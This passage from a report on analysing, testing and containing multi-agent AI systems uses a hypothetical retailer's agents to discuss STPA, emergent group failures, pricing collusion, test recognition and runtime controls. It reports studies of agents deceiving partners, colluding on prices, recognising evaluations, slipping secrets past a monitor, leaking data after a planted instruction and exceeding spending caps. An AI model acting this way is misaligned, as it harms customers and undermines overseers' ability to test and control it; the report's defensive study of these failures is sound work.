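That step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe actions could come about. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider equipment failures, flawed decision rules, unsafe commands from other controllers and wrong process models. A process model may be wrong because information is false, misread, late or missing. They single out the controller that assumes a default value when no information arrives, as the refund agent does. The stock agent instead receives the correct number of refunds and misinterprets it. The analyst should also ask why a correct command might have no effect, such as when the fraud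 agent issues a hold that never reaches the payment system.

To cover security, the analyst asks how an adversary could cause each scenario. A fraudster who noticed the timeouts could pad every claim with hundreds of pages.

The scenarios lead to new requirements. The refund agent should pay only after an explicit clearance, and should send any claim that times out to an employee. The stock agent should count returned kettles rather than refunds, and should not treat sales lost to empty shelves as a lack of demand. The retailer then has to check these requirements against its other hazards. Reviewing 20 claims a day at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, which is easily manageable. But if the fraud agent went down for an hour, about 83 claims would pile up and take one employee almost three hours to review, while honest customers waited. If the retailer decides to accept this risk, it will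 have a record of why.

### Starting from capabilities or from known kinds of failure

A large organisation may have too many agents to analyse each one in this way. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) consider it unsustainable in the long run to assess every system in depth. Their Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework starts with what an agent can do. It comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and is unrelated to TrustX's classification scheme, also called ARC. Khoo, Foo and Lee analyse capabilities rather than tools because many tools do the same thing, a single tool can allow many actions, and people without technical training can understand the risk of an action.

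Under the framework, an organisation examines an agent's components, its capabilities and the design of the system around it. For each of these, the organisation considers what harm could follow if the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions, and enters the plausible scenarios in a risk register. The retailer's refund agent can carry out business transactions, so one entry might be that it pays a fraudster because the fraud check is unavailable. The framework suggests controls for each risk at three levels. Organisations must adopt the most basic controls as they stand, may adapt the standard ones, and should add the rest for high-risk systems.

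This is quicker than STPA and easier to repeat across hundreds of agents, but it would probably miss the problem with the kettles, because the stock agent performs as instructed, its tools work and nobody manipulates it. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support. That keeps the register manageable but would exclude a failure that nobody has yet seen. They use "hazard" for the resulting harm, such as a data breach, whereas in STPA a hazard comes before the loss.

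A third approach starts from known ways that groups of agents fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies these failures by the agents' objectives. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different objectives reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, for example as sellers setting prices.

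One experiment demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. One copy was trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, following Indian convention. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes without this training, and in 31 of 40 after it. The setting is artificial and the model is now old, but the point does not depend on the model being weak, since either convention works well if everyone follows it.

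The retailer's refund and fraud agents could also come into conflict because their aims can clash. The timeout fits less well because it has little to do with the agents' objectives. Hammond and colleagues cover failures of this sort under seven risk factors, most of which apply to the retailer.

| Risk factor | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents have different information | The refund agent cannot tell that a check is still running |
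| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link alters the whole group | A slower fraud check empties the shelves |
| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour bad behaviour | Managers keep whichever version closes most complaints |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' responses to one another form feedback loops | Low stock reduces sales, which reduces orders |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on | A supplier's agent doubts that an order is firm |
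| Emergent agency | The group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Unlikely with three narrow agents |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new ways to attack | A fraudster causes timeouts on purpose |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to examine how errors spread, accumulate, feed back and become correlated through shared components. Lists like these are good prompts, but *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) identifies their main weakness. A taxonomy can name a phenomenon such as collusion, but it can't determine which rules of interaction will produce it. Someone at the retailer could understand feedback loops and still not notice that subtracting refunds from sales creates one. The lists are therefore most useful in the last step of STPA, when the analyst already has a model of the particular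 system and needs ideas for scenarios.

### Trials on AI agents

Leveson and Thomas, leading advocates of STPA, report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, using far fewer resources. The comparisons did not involve language-model agents. The evidence on agents consists of a few small trials.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a hypothetical research agent working inside an AI company. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this agent, a structured argument that it was acceptably safe. Using STPA, Mylius made explicit several technical, human and organisational causes of failure that the sketch had not. The comparison is a little unfair because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might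 have found the same causes. Still, the trial suggests that a systematic search finds causes of failure that informal discussion can miss. According to Mylius, AI companies' published safety frameworks mostly describe informal discussion.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns the results of an adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) into rules that software can enforce. In its example, an agent that resolves calendar conflicts moves a user's work meeting to make room for a medical appointment. Every tool works correctly, but the agent's email to colleagues reveals what the appointment is for. The analysis covers the other people at the meeting as well as the user, and produces two requirements: emails must leave out private details unless the user agrees, and everyone attending must hear of a change promptly.

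Doshi and colleagues then built a formal model of the agent's possible actions and had a program check every sequence up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The program checked a model rather than a working agent, and the method relies on private data being labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues limited the method to agents with narrow tasks because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

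A common objection to STPA is that it takes too much work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions, which could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. However, Mylius cites a Google pilot on service reliability, not AI, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if known earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. A company can also limit the work by starting with its most serious losses and stopping when further scenarios no longer seem worth the effort.

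*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models were effective at going through the checklist of unsafe control actions. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of AI-assisted safety tools, which revealed hazards in the tools themselves, such as unrecorded calls to the model, instructions that change between runs, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The retailer should also be wary of using the same model for its agents and for the analysis. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

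### What the model leaves out

STPA can examine only the system that the analyst has described. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a system's boundary is the analyst's abstraction, and recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. They also state that the four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete, but this applies only to the commands in the model and does not cover a command or connection that the analyst left out.

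Such omissions are more likely with AI agents than with aircraft brakes, because agents can create new connections while they work. Suppose the refund agent saves a note in a customer's file saying that claims from this address are usually genuine, and the fraud agent later reads it. The refund agent now influences the check on its own payments, although the table of controllers shows no such link. Reid and colleagues describe how something one agent made up can enter a shared workspace, where other agents treat it as fact and build on it. Some agents can also start new agents, adding controllers that did not exist when the analyst drew the diagram.

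Analysts can reduce this problem by listing every place each agent can write and every agent that can read what is there. The retailer could then block the links it does not need and repeat the analysis whenever permissions change. An agent that found a way around those permissions would be harder to anticipate.

The process model is also less certain when the controller is a language model. An engineer can read the rule by which a brake controller decides that an aircraft has landed, but can't read in the same way how the refund agent will respond to a missing reply, which may depend on the wording of the claim. STPA is designed to cover the worst case and gives no probabilities, so the retailer can use it to learn that a timeout might empty the shelves, but not how often this would happen. To estimate the frequency, the retailer has to delay some fraud checks on purpose and run all three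 agents together for long enough to see what happens to the orders.

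## Testing for behaviour that arises from interaction

An experimenter can identify emergent behaviour by comparing what an agent does alone with what several agents do together, or by keeping the agents the same and changing how they interact. For example, the experimenter could delay the retailer's fraud checks while all three agents run.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies fifteen risks in small simulations, one of which shows why testing a single agent is not enough. Five agents share a server that can supply 20 units of computing power per round, and each may request between 2 and 8. If the total requested, *R*, exceeds 20, each agent receives its request multiplied by (20/*R*)². An agent tested alone can request 8 and receive 8, which harms nobody. But if all five request 8, each receives only 2, which is less than the 4 each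 would receive if they all requested 4.

Any one agent still benefits from requesting more. If four agents request 4 and the fifth requests 8, the fifth receives about 5.6 and the others 2.8 each. Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, one of which made avoiding overload the main goal, but none stopped the agents from overloading the server.

### Groups with preferences that their members lack

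In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five encounters in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. The main experiments used groups of 24 copies of one model, with 20 to 40 runs for each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama). These groups settled on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200 agents.

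The groups also favoured particular letters. When the choice was between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet groups of the same agents tended to settle on M because of how the agents responded to failure. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45%. By the third encounter, about 56% of choices were M, and each successful match on M made the next one more likely.

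This asymmetry is strictly a property of the single agent. A tester could have found it by giving one agent the right history, but would first have needed to know which histories a group produces. The same research group later tested models this way. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations, and the results closely matched those from live models.

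The researchers still had to run the simulation to learn what a group would do. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more agents reversed this preference. A test with a pair of agents would therefore have given the wrong answer for a group of 24. When the choice was between "her" and "his", the four models had almost the same individual tendencies, yet groups of agents running on two of the models settled on "her", and groups running on the other two settled on "his".

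In these experiments, any agent could meet any other, which is rare in practice. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 settled on the same word whatever the network, while in the other two the word depended on the network.

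The network mattered more for resistance to attack. Passaro and colleagues added agents that always used the losing word and measured how many it took to convert the rest. On the most uneven network, these agents typically had to make up 3% of the population if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they held the least-connected ones. Most models' populations were also easier to convert on a network than when any two agents could meet, so a test that pairs agents at random may overstate a system's robustness.

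The choices in these games are trivial, the models date from early 2025 or before, and each population used only one model. A retailer with three agents hardly has a population. Still, the experiments give it a reason to test with the same number of agents, connected in the same way, as it will use in deployment.

### Acceptable steps that break a shared rule

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, used more recent models and tasks closer to office work. They built five simulated workflows and ran them 1,158 times, testing ten models from seven vendors on each. They counted a failure as an interaction failure only if they could show where the agents' work met, how that point contributed to the failure, which organisational rule the agents broke, and which steps in the log proved it.

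One workflow resembles the retailer's. Five service agents deal with the same customer in turn, and each may pay compensation up to its own limit. The company also caps the customer's total at $40 a quarter. Every agent can look up earlier payments, but the agents' combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. A reviewer who checked each payment against the paying agent's limit could have found nothing wrong. The agents paid more and checked earlier payments less often when they were under stronger pressure to perform.

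| Workflow | Failure | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents compensate one customer | The total exceeds the shared cap | 47 of 60 runs |
| An agent reviews the cause of an incident | It wrongly blames an outside vendor | 24 of 120 runs if a powerful vice-president makes the claim, 2 of 120 if an intern does |
| Agents pass on notes about a discount | The customer's email misstates whether the company has approved it or is considering it | 38 of 150 runs |
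| One agent requests restricted records from another | Someone without permission receives them | 70 of 90 runs |
| Agents choose a contract reviewer | The contract goes to a reviewer who lacks the necessary policy documents | 149 of 240 runs |

No model was safest on all five. GPT-5.6 Terra sent the contract to the wrong reviewer in only 17% of its runs but disclosed restricted records in 67%. Grok 4.3 misstated the discount in 1 of 15 runs but disclosed restricted records in 9 of 9. Each model had few runs, but a good result on one kind of interaction is a poor guide to results on another.

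Some failures stopped before they did harm. The mistake reached approval in only 6 of the 240 contract runs. In the records workflow, by contrast, the agent that relayed the answers passed on 70 of the 73 disclosures it received. Testers therefore need to record where a failure starts and whether later steps stop it, since the two may need different repairs.

Huang and colleagues found a more extreme effect of authority than Ma and colleagues did with their vice-president. In a simulated clinic, five agents worked on a treatment plan in sequence. The second proposed the plan that medical guidelines supported, and the third, instructed to play a biased senior clinician, proposed a worse one. When the last two agents' instructions did not mention the clinician's standing, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When they described the clinician as highly experienced, the final plan was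 wrong in all ten, even though they also included a warning that authorities can be mistaken.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but all twenty runs used the same patient, so we cannot tell from them how often this would happen across a hospital's cases. It is also unclear what the agents were responding to. Ma and colleagues ran 48 more trials to separate the effect of a person's title from that of their power over the reviewer. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, but the title alone did not raise it. With so few trials, a difference of that size would appear about 7% of the time even if power had no effect.

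Most of the fifteen experiments have samples of this size or smaller. In one, seven agents that relied on popular sources outnumbered three that checked specialist ones, and the group ultimately accepted a false news story in 6 of 10 runs. In another, an agent with sole access to a map misreported 72 of 128 values to its partner. Huang and colleagues interpret this as strategic deception because the agent had a secondary goal of raising its own score. But they did not run a version without that goal, so some of the false reports may have been mistakes.

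Two copies of GPT-4o mini tried to pass a secret number past a third agent that blocked anything numerical, and failed in all ten runs. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models.

### Pricing agents that never agreed to collude

Suppose the retailer adds an agent that sets prices. Testing it against a fixed list of competitors' prices would not show what happens when the competitors respond. Economists were studying this problem before language models could set prices.

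In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the economists forced one program to undercut the other, the other lowered its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This response makes the result look like collusion rather than slow learning. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour, which limited the practical threat.

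Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave pricing decisions to GPT-4 agents, which quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the instructions warned against actions that reduce profitability than when they pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The analysis linked the high prices to the agents' concern about starting a price war. *Agentic Microphysics* cites other work in which language-model agents divided a market between them, also without being told to.

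In Huang and colleagues' version, three sellers offer identical goods that cost them $10 each. The cheapest seller makes the sale, and sellers that tie share the profit. If all three charge $15, each earns about $1.67 a round, or $16.70 over ten rounds. A seller that drops to $14 earns $4 in that round. If the others keep charging $15, it earns $40 over ten rounds, but if they respond by charging $10, it earns nothing more. High prices therefore last only if the sellers expect retaliation.

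Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the agents also had a patient, long-term personality. Differences this small could easily be chance. Unlike the Q-learning programs, the sellers could also send one another messages. Huang and colleagues define collusion as including retaliation that makes undercutting unprofitable, but their test measured only prices. Like the work of Fish and colleagues, their experiment shows that much may depend on the instructions, but it otherwise adds little to the earlier case.

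A company testing its pricing agent should let simulated competitors react to its prices, and should force one of them to cut its own price to see how the agent responds. Instructing the agent not to collude may not be enough, so remedies also have to involve the market's rules.

### Finding which rule causes a pattern

A harmful result in a group test does not show what to change. *Agentic Microphysics* proposes a five-step method for finding out:

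1. Choose a harmful pattern to investigate, such as collusion.
2. Write down specific rules of interaction that might produce it.
3. Run agents under those rules and see whether the pattern appears.
4. Change the rules or the agents and see whether it stops.
5. Compare the results with evidence from real deployments.

These rules include who can send messages to whom, what each agent can see, whether agents act in turn or at the same time, and what they remember. If the pattern disappears when one rule changes, that rule is probably part of the cause.

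*Agentic Microphysics* gives the example of a simulated news feed of 48 items in random order, from which agents chose items to endorse. The experimenters hid the number of earlier endorsements in some conditions and showed a real or invented number in others. Agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions. Among those items, a visible endorsement made selection more likely, but larger numbers had no consistent further effect. Agents did not select items low in the feed, however popular those items appeared. Someone who saw only the final endorsements might have concluded that the agents were copying one another, when position was the main cause. The paper does not name the models or give the number of runs, so the example is more useful for its design than for its result.

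The retailer could apply the same design to its kettle shortage by changing the rule for paying refunds and the rule for ordering stock separately. If its analysis is right, and the fraud agent recognises the false claims once it has time to read them, the four combinations should give these results:

| | Stock agent subtracts refunds | Stock agent subtracts returned kettles |
|---|---|---|
| **Refund agent may pay without clearance** | 20 false refunds a day, stock falls by 20 a day | 20 false refunds a day, stock steady |
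| **Refund agent must wait for clearance** | No false refunds, stock steady | No false refunds, stock steady |

Either change prevents the shortage, but only the new clearance rule stops the fraud. A retailer that tried only the new stock rule might therefore think it had solved the whole problem. If stock still fell under both new rules, the analysis would have missed another cause.

Ma and colleagues partly automated this process. One AI model read the log of a failed run and found the cause, another changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. The researchers then reran the workflow. In the restricted-records case, the repair passed the original requester's permissions along with the request. Across all five workflows, the original failure recurred in 3 of 100 new runs, but a new audit of those runs also produced 30 findings outside the original failures.

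The number of failures found also depends on which model audits the logs. With identical instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged all 44 logs that contained a known failure, while Grok 4.20 flagged 18. Off-the-shelf tools offer limited help. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) compared 22 products for managing agents and judged that none fully covered behaviour that emerges in groups.

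### Agents that fail together

Correlated failure means that many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, instructions or data. Telukunta and colleagues list it among the main reasons groups of agents are hard to predict. It can happen without any communication. In the news feed example, if every agent favours the top few items, anyone who controls the ranking can redirect all of them at once.

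A shared fault weakens a vote just as it weakens a second check. Suppose the retailer has three copies of its fraud agent vote on each claim, and each copy is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong on 2.8% of claims, or 56 a day. If all three are wrong on the same claims, the majority is wrong on 10%, or 200 a day, and the retailer has paid for two extra copies that prevent no errors. The retailer can test for this by giving all the copies the same claims and counting how often they are wrong together.

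Using models from different vendors should help when the fault lies in the model, but it will help less when the fault lies in the workflow. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, all ten models produced the main failure in four of the five workflows. Different models can make the same mistake when they work with the same incomplete information, so the retailer should look for shared causes in its instructions and data as well as in its choice of supplier.

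### What a test without failures proves

Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, which is success on repeated trials. Suppose the retailer runs 3,000 simulated claims through its agents and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 0.1% and smaller for any higher rate, so 0.1% is the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

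If a large test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. At 2,000 claims a day, a rate of 0.1% means two failures a day. To be equally confident of no more than one failure a month, or one in 60,000 claims, the retailer would need about 180,000 runs without a failure.

Small tests prove much less. The ten attempts to smuggle out a number all failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. The repair for restricted records worked in all 20 new runs, but it could still fail up to 14% of the time.

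The calculation also assumes that each run provides new information. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of only 30 different claims, each repeated 100 times. If the agents always treat the same claim in the same way, the retailer has really done 30 tests. The upper bound is then 9.5%, or 190 failures a day. In practice, repeated runs will vary somewhat. Statisticians approximate the effective number of runs as

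*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of repeats of each claim and *ρ* is the correlation between repeats. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 3,000 runs to about 275. The bound rises to 1.1%, or about 22 failures a day. More varied claims would therefore improve the test more than further repeats.

The bound also fails if real use differs from the test. Suppose the 3,000 test claims are all different this time, but only 30 include very long documents. For claims of that type, the retailer has only 30 tests and a bound of 9.5%. This hardly matters while such claims make up 1% of the total. But if fraudsters learn that long documents cause timeouts, and the share rises to a fifth, the retailer will receive 400 such claims a day, and up to 38 of them could fail.

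Some failures cannot appear in a test of single claims. The kettle shortage takes a week to develop, so each run has to simulate at least that long. Sixty fortnight-long runs without a shortage would put an upper bound of about 5% on the chance of one per fortnight, so there could still be more than one shortage a year on average. Watching for the cause, such as a gap between refunds and returned goods, would take less testing than waiting for enough shortages to count.

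### Tests that agents recognise

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. It need not be planning to deceive, since training may simply have linked test-like inputs with cautious answers. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident from one of its own tests in 2026, newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

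The statistics can be badly misleading if agents recognise the tests. If the retailer's agents recognise 90% of the test claims and never fail on those, only 300 of the 3,000 runs provide information about real use. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1%, or 20 failures a day instead of two. Recognition may also be correlated across agents, because one that notices an implausible customer could record this in a shared file that every other agent reads.

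The retailer can make tests harder to recognise by using the real tools, a normal mix of easy and difficult cases, and past claims with personal details replaced. It can also search the agents' written reasoning for mentions of testing, although an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. If the agents behave differently on similar claims after release, the test was probably not realistic enough.

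### Whether simulated groups show anything real

A sceptic could argue that these experiments reveal more about prompts than about groups of agents, and some of the evidence supports this. Huang and colleagues gave agents personalities such as "reward-seeking", and the biased clinician was following instructions to be biased. The letter game rewarded matching, so the agents unsurprisingly learned to match. *Agentic Microphysics* calls validation the central problem for simulations of this kind, and says the opacity and randomness of language models may make it worse.

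The objection is weaker for the finding that groups favoured particular letters, because nothing in the instructions favoured M over Q. Flint Ashery and colleagues also shuffled the order of the letters for every agent at every encounter, tested whether the models understood the rules, and found similar results with different prompts.

Deployed agents also run on prompts, so they are sensitive to wording too. If one sentence about a clinician's experience can change every result in a simulated clinic, a hospital should want to know what is in its own agents' prompts. The frequency of a behaviour in simulation does not carry over to deployment. Service agents exceeded the cap in 78% of Ma and colleagues' runs, but a particular company should not expect the same figure, because its customers, limits and instructions will differ.

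Some evidence comes from outside purpose-built simulations. Ma and colleagues used their auditing model to examine 100 logs that other researchers had collected from seven existing multi-agent systems, and it reported 29 problems. In one, an agent that had not yet been able to run a test passed on a prediction of the result. The planning agent treated the prediction as real and declared the software fixed. These logs came from benchmark tasks rather than from companies, but nobody had designed the systems to fail this way. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had also coordinated without being told to. According to Passaro and colleagues, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

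The published experiments are therefore most useful as a list of things that can go wrong, and the retailer has to measure for itself how often they do. It is better placed to do this than most researchers because it has the real instructions, the real tools and years of old claims. However, it has no data on next year's claims or on the agents that customers may soon use to submit them.

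## Limiting what agents can do

The retailer cannot test its agents on every claim customers might send, but it can cap refunds in advance. The cap limits the loss from a wrong decision, whether the mistake came from a forged document, a software fault or an odd exchange between two agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

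### Whether to use an agent at all

The simplest limit is not to use an agent. The agencies, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, suggest that organisations first consider other solutions, including dropping a low-value process. They would use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA tells organisations to weigh risk against benefit for each use, set limits, and then decide whether they can accept the remaining risk, but it does not restrict agents to such tasks.

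Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework includes a case study of Dayos, an automation company that replaced its own IT help desk software with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored each kind of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort requests into three tiers, and the retailer could do the same.

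| Tier | Share of requests | Examples at Dayos | What the agent may do | Possible equivalent at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with later audits of a sample | Refunds of up to $200 that have passed the fraud check |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve | Larger refunds, and claims whose fraud check timed out |
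| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing | Changes to refund limits or customers' bank details |

Scoring the feasibility of review is sensible, because an approval step is ineffective if nobody has time to carry it out. Putting access requests in the lowest tier is more doubtful. Dayos treats them as fully reversible, but if the agent gives the wrong person access to payroll files, withdrawing access the next day does not undo the disclosure of any salaries that person has already seen. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year on licences but gives no error rate.

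The refund agent would probably fail the Five Eyes test, since it handles customers' data and pays out money that is hard to recover. A single $40 refund is a small risk, but $80,000 a day in refunds is not. But the guidance also explains at length how to control agents that take high-impact actions, so the agencies seem to expect many organisations to go further than they advise. A retailer that goes further needs limits tight enough to make the worst case tolerable.

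### Tools, data and reversibility

Both sets of guidance recommend least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) describes a popular open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat apps. By default, OpenClaw instead inherits every privilege of the account that installed it, and in a shared channel it may take instructions from anyone present. IMDA recommends running several agents with narrow roles instead of a single agent with access to everything.

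Permission to read is usually less dangerous than permission to write. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company gives broad write access to an agent that installs security updates. Someone outside the IT team asks the agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The retailer's refund agent needs to read the order behind a claim, but it doesn't need to write to the customer files that the fraud agent reads.

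An agent also cannot leak data it never receives. Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's framework, runs its payroll with an agent that receives only reference codes for employees. The salaries and bank details stay inside a secure hardware area, which does the calculations and blocks any action outside the limits the head of human resources approved for that month.

Designers can make some actions reversible. IMDA lists payments as irreversible, but the retailer's payment system could hold each approved refund for 24 hours so that staff could cancel a bad batch before any money left. Honest customers would wait a day longer for their refunds. If the retailer issued store credit instead, customers would receive it at once, and the retailer could still cancel it until they spent it.

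### Isolation and short-lived credentials

Isolation limits the damage when permissions turn out to be wrong. IMDA recommends running OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine. It warns that a software container, a common way of separating programs, may not be enough on its own, because containers share parts of the underlying system and programs can escape them. The agent's outgoing requests should pass through an intermediary that controls which services the agent may contact and how often.

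IMDA also wants the off switch, the network rules and the logging in a separate system that the agent cannot change. This separation matters more than the choice of container. If the refund agent can edit its own spending limit, the limit protects the retailer only as long as the agent doesn't change it.

Credentials are the keys and tokens that programs use to prove their identity. Anyone who copies a permanent key to the refund system can use it until somebody notices. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends credentials that expire when a job ends. For OpenClaw, IMDA advises that the agent never hold the real credential. The agent sends each request with a placeholder, which an intermediary replaces with a short-lived credential from a secure store. If each of the retailer's credentials covered one claim for five minutes, someone who stole one could take at most $200. These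 limits would not stop the agent itself from making a bad payment, because it would be using a valid credential.

### Spending and rate caps

With no cap on total refunds, the refund agent could pay out $400,000 in a day. Suppose the payment system refuses to pay more than $7,000 in any hour, and the agent cannot change this limit. Refunds average about $3,300 an hour, so the cap leaves room for busy hours. If the agent starts paying $200 on every claim, it reaches the cap after 35 refunds, or about 25 minutes at the usual rate. The loss is then at most $7,000 if someone stops the agent within the hour, but it can reach $168,000 if nobody stops it for a day.

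The hourly cap therefore works best with an alarm that sounds when payments reach it. A second cap of $100,000 a day would reduce the loss on an unattended day by $68,000. If the hourly cap resets on the hour, an agent could pay $7,000 just before two o'clock and another $7,000 just after. A cap on any sixty consecutive minutes would prevent this.

A cap does not stop faults that look like normal business. If the agent approved every false claim at the usual $40, spending would stay near $3,300 an hour and never reach the cap. A cap can also delay payments to honest customers. In an hour with 200 valid claims averaging $40, the last 25 customers would have to wait. A fraudster could cause the same delay by flooding the system with claims.

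The stock agent needs a different limit, since a maximum order would not have prevented the kettle shortage, when the agent ordered too few. A rule that sends a buyer any order more than 20% below the usual level would have caught the 22% drop from 90 kettles to 70.

### Structural, rule-based and prompt-layer controls

The retailer could also tell the agent in its prompt not to spend more than $7,000 an hour. IMDA prefers structural and rule-based controls to prompt-layer controls like this one, especially for high-risk actions. It considers model-based controls, in which a model evaluates content, useful where fixed rules cannot describe the danger well.

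| Control | Example for the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | It has no tool for changing bank details | Blocks legitimate uses of the tool as well |
| Rule-based | The payment system rejects refunds above $200 | Misses cases that the rule's author did not foresee |
| Model-based | A second model flags documents that look forged | May be fooled in the same way as the first |
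| Prompt-layer | Its instructions set a limit of $200 | The agent may ignore, misread or lose the instruction |

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) compares controls by how they affect an agent's path, the sequence of steps it takes. A prompt makes bad paths less likely but cannot block them. Removing a tool eliminates every path that uses it. Checks that run inside the agent's own program are stronger than a prompt but weaker than removing a tool, because an agent that can write code may be able to bypass them.

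Enforcing rules outside an agent can work much better than putting them in its prompt. In a small experiment in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) gave an agent access to secret merger plans and exposed it to a planted message about a compulsory audit. With only a prompt forbidding leaks, the agent sent the plans to the attacker in all five trials. With rules enforced outside the agent, it never did in five trials. The difference is clear, but five trials are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45% under external enforcement.

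### Rules that judge a sequence of actions

The controls described so far mostly judge one action at a time, but a series of permitted actions can still cause harm. For example, a customer might upload a document containing a hidden instruction. The refund agent reads it, opens another customer's file, and emails that person's address to the first customer. The agent needs permission for each of these steps in its normal work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time by chaining steps that each look harmless.

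Kaptein and colleagues propose judging each action by a rule that takes four inputs:

probability of violation = *f*(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation).

The last input is needed because an agent's own history may not contain the relevant facts. In the experiment where five service agents overspent a shared $40 limit, no single agent's payments broke the rule, so the rule has to count what all five have paid.

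FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, puts this idea into practice. It records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action takes effect, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a language for querying databases. A rule against the leak above would be:

Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*).

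An event is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends, directly or indirectly, on an event that does. Secrecy spreads in the same way. The email to the customer depends on both the uploaded document and the other person's file, so FORGE blocks it. FORGE allows an ordinary reply that depends on only one of them.

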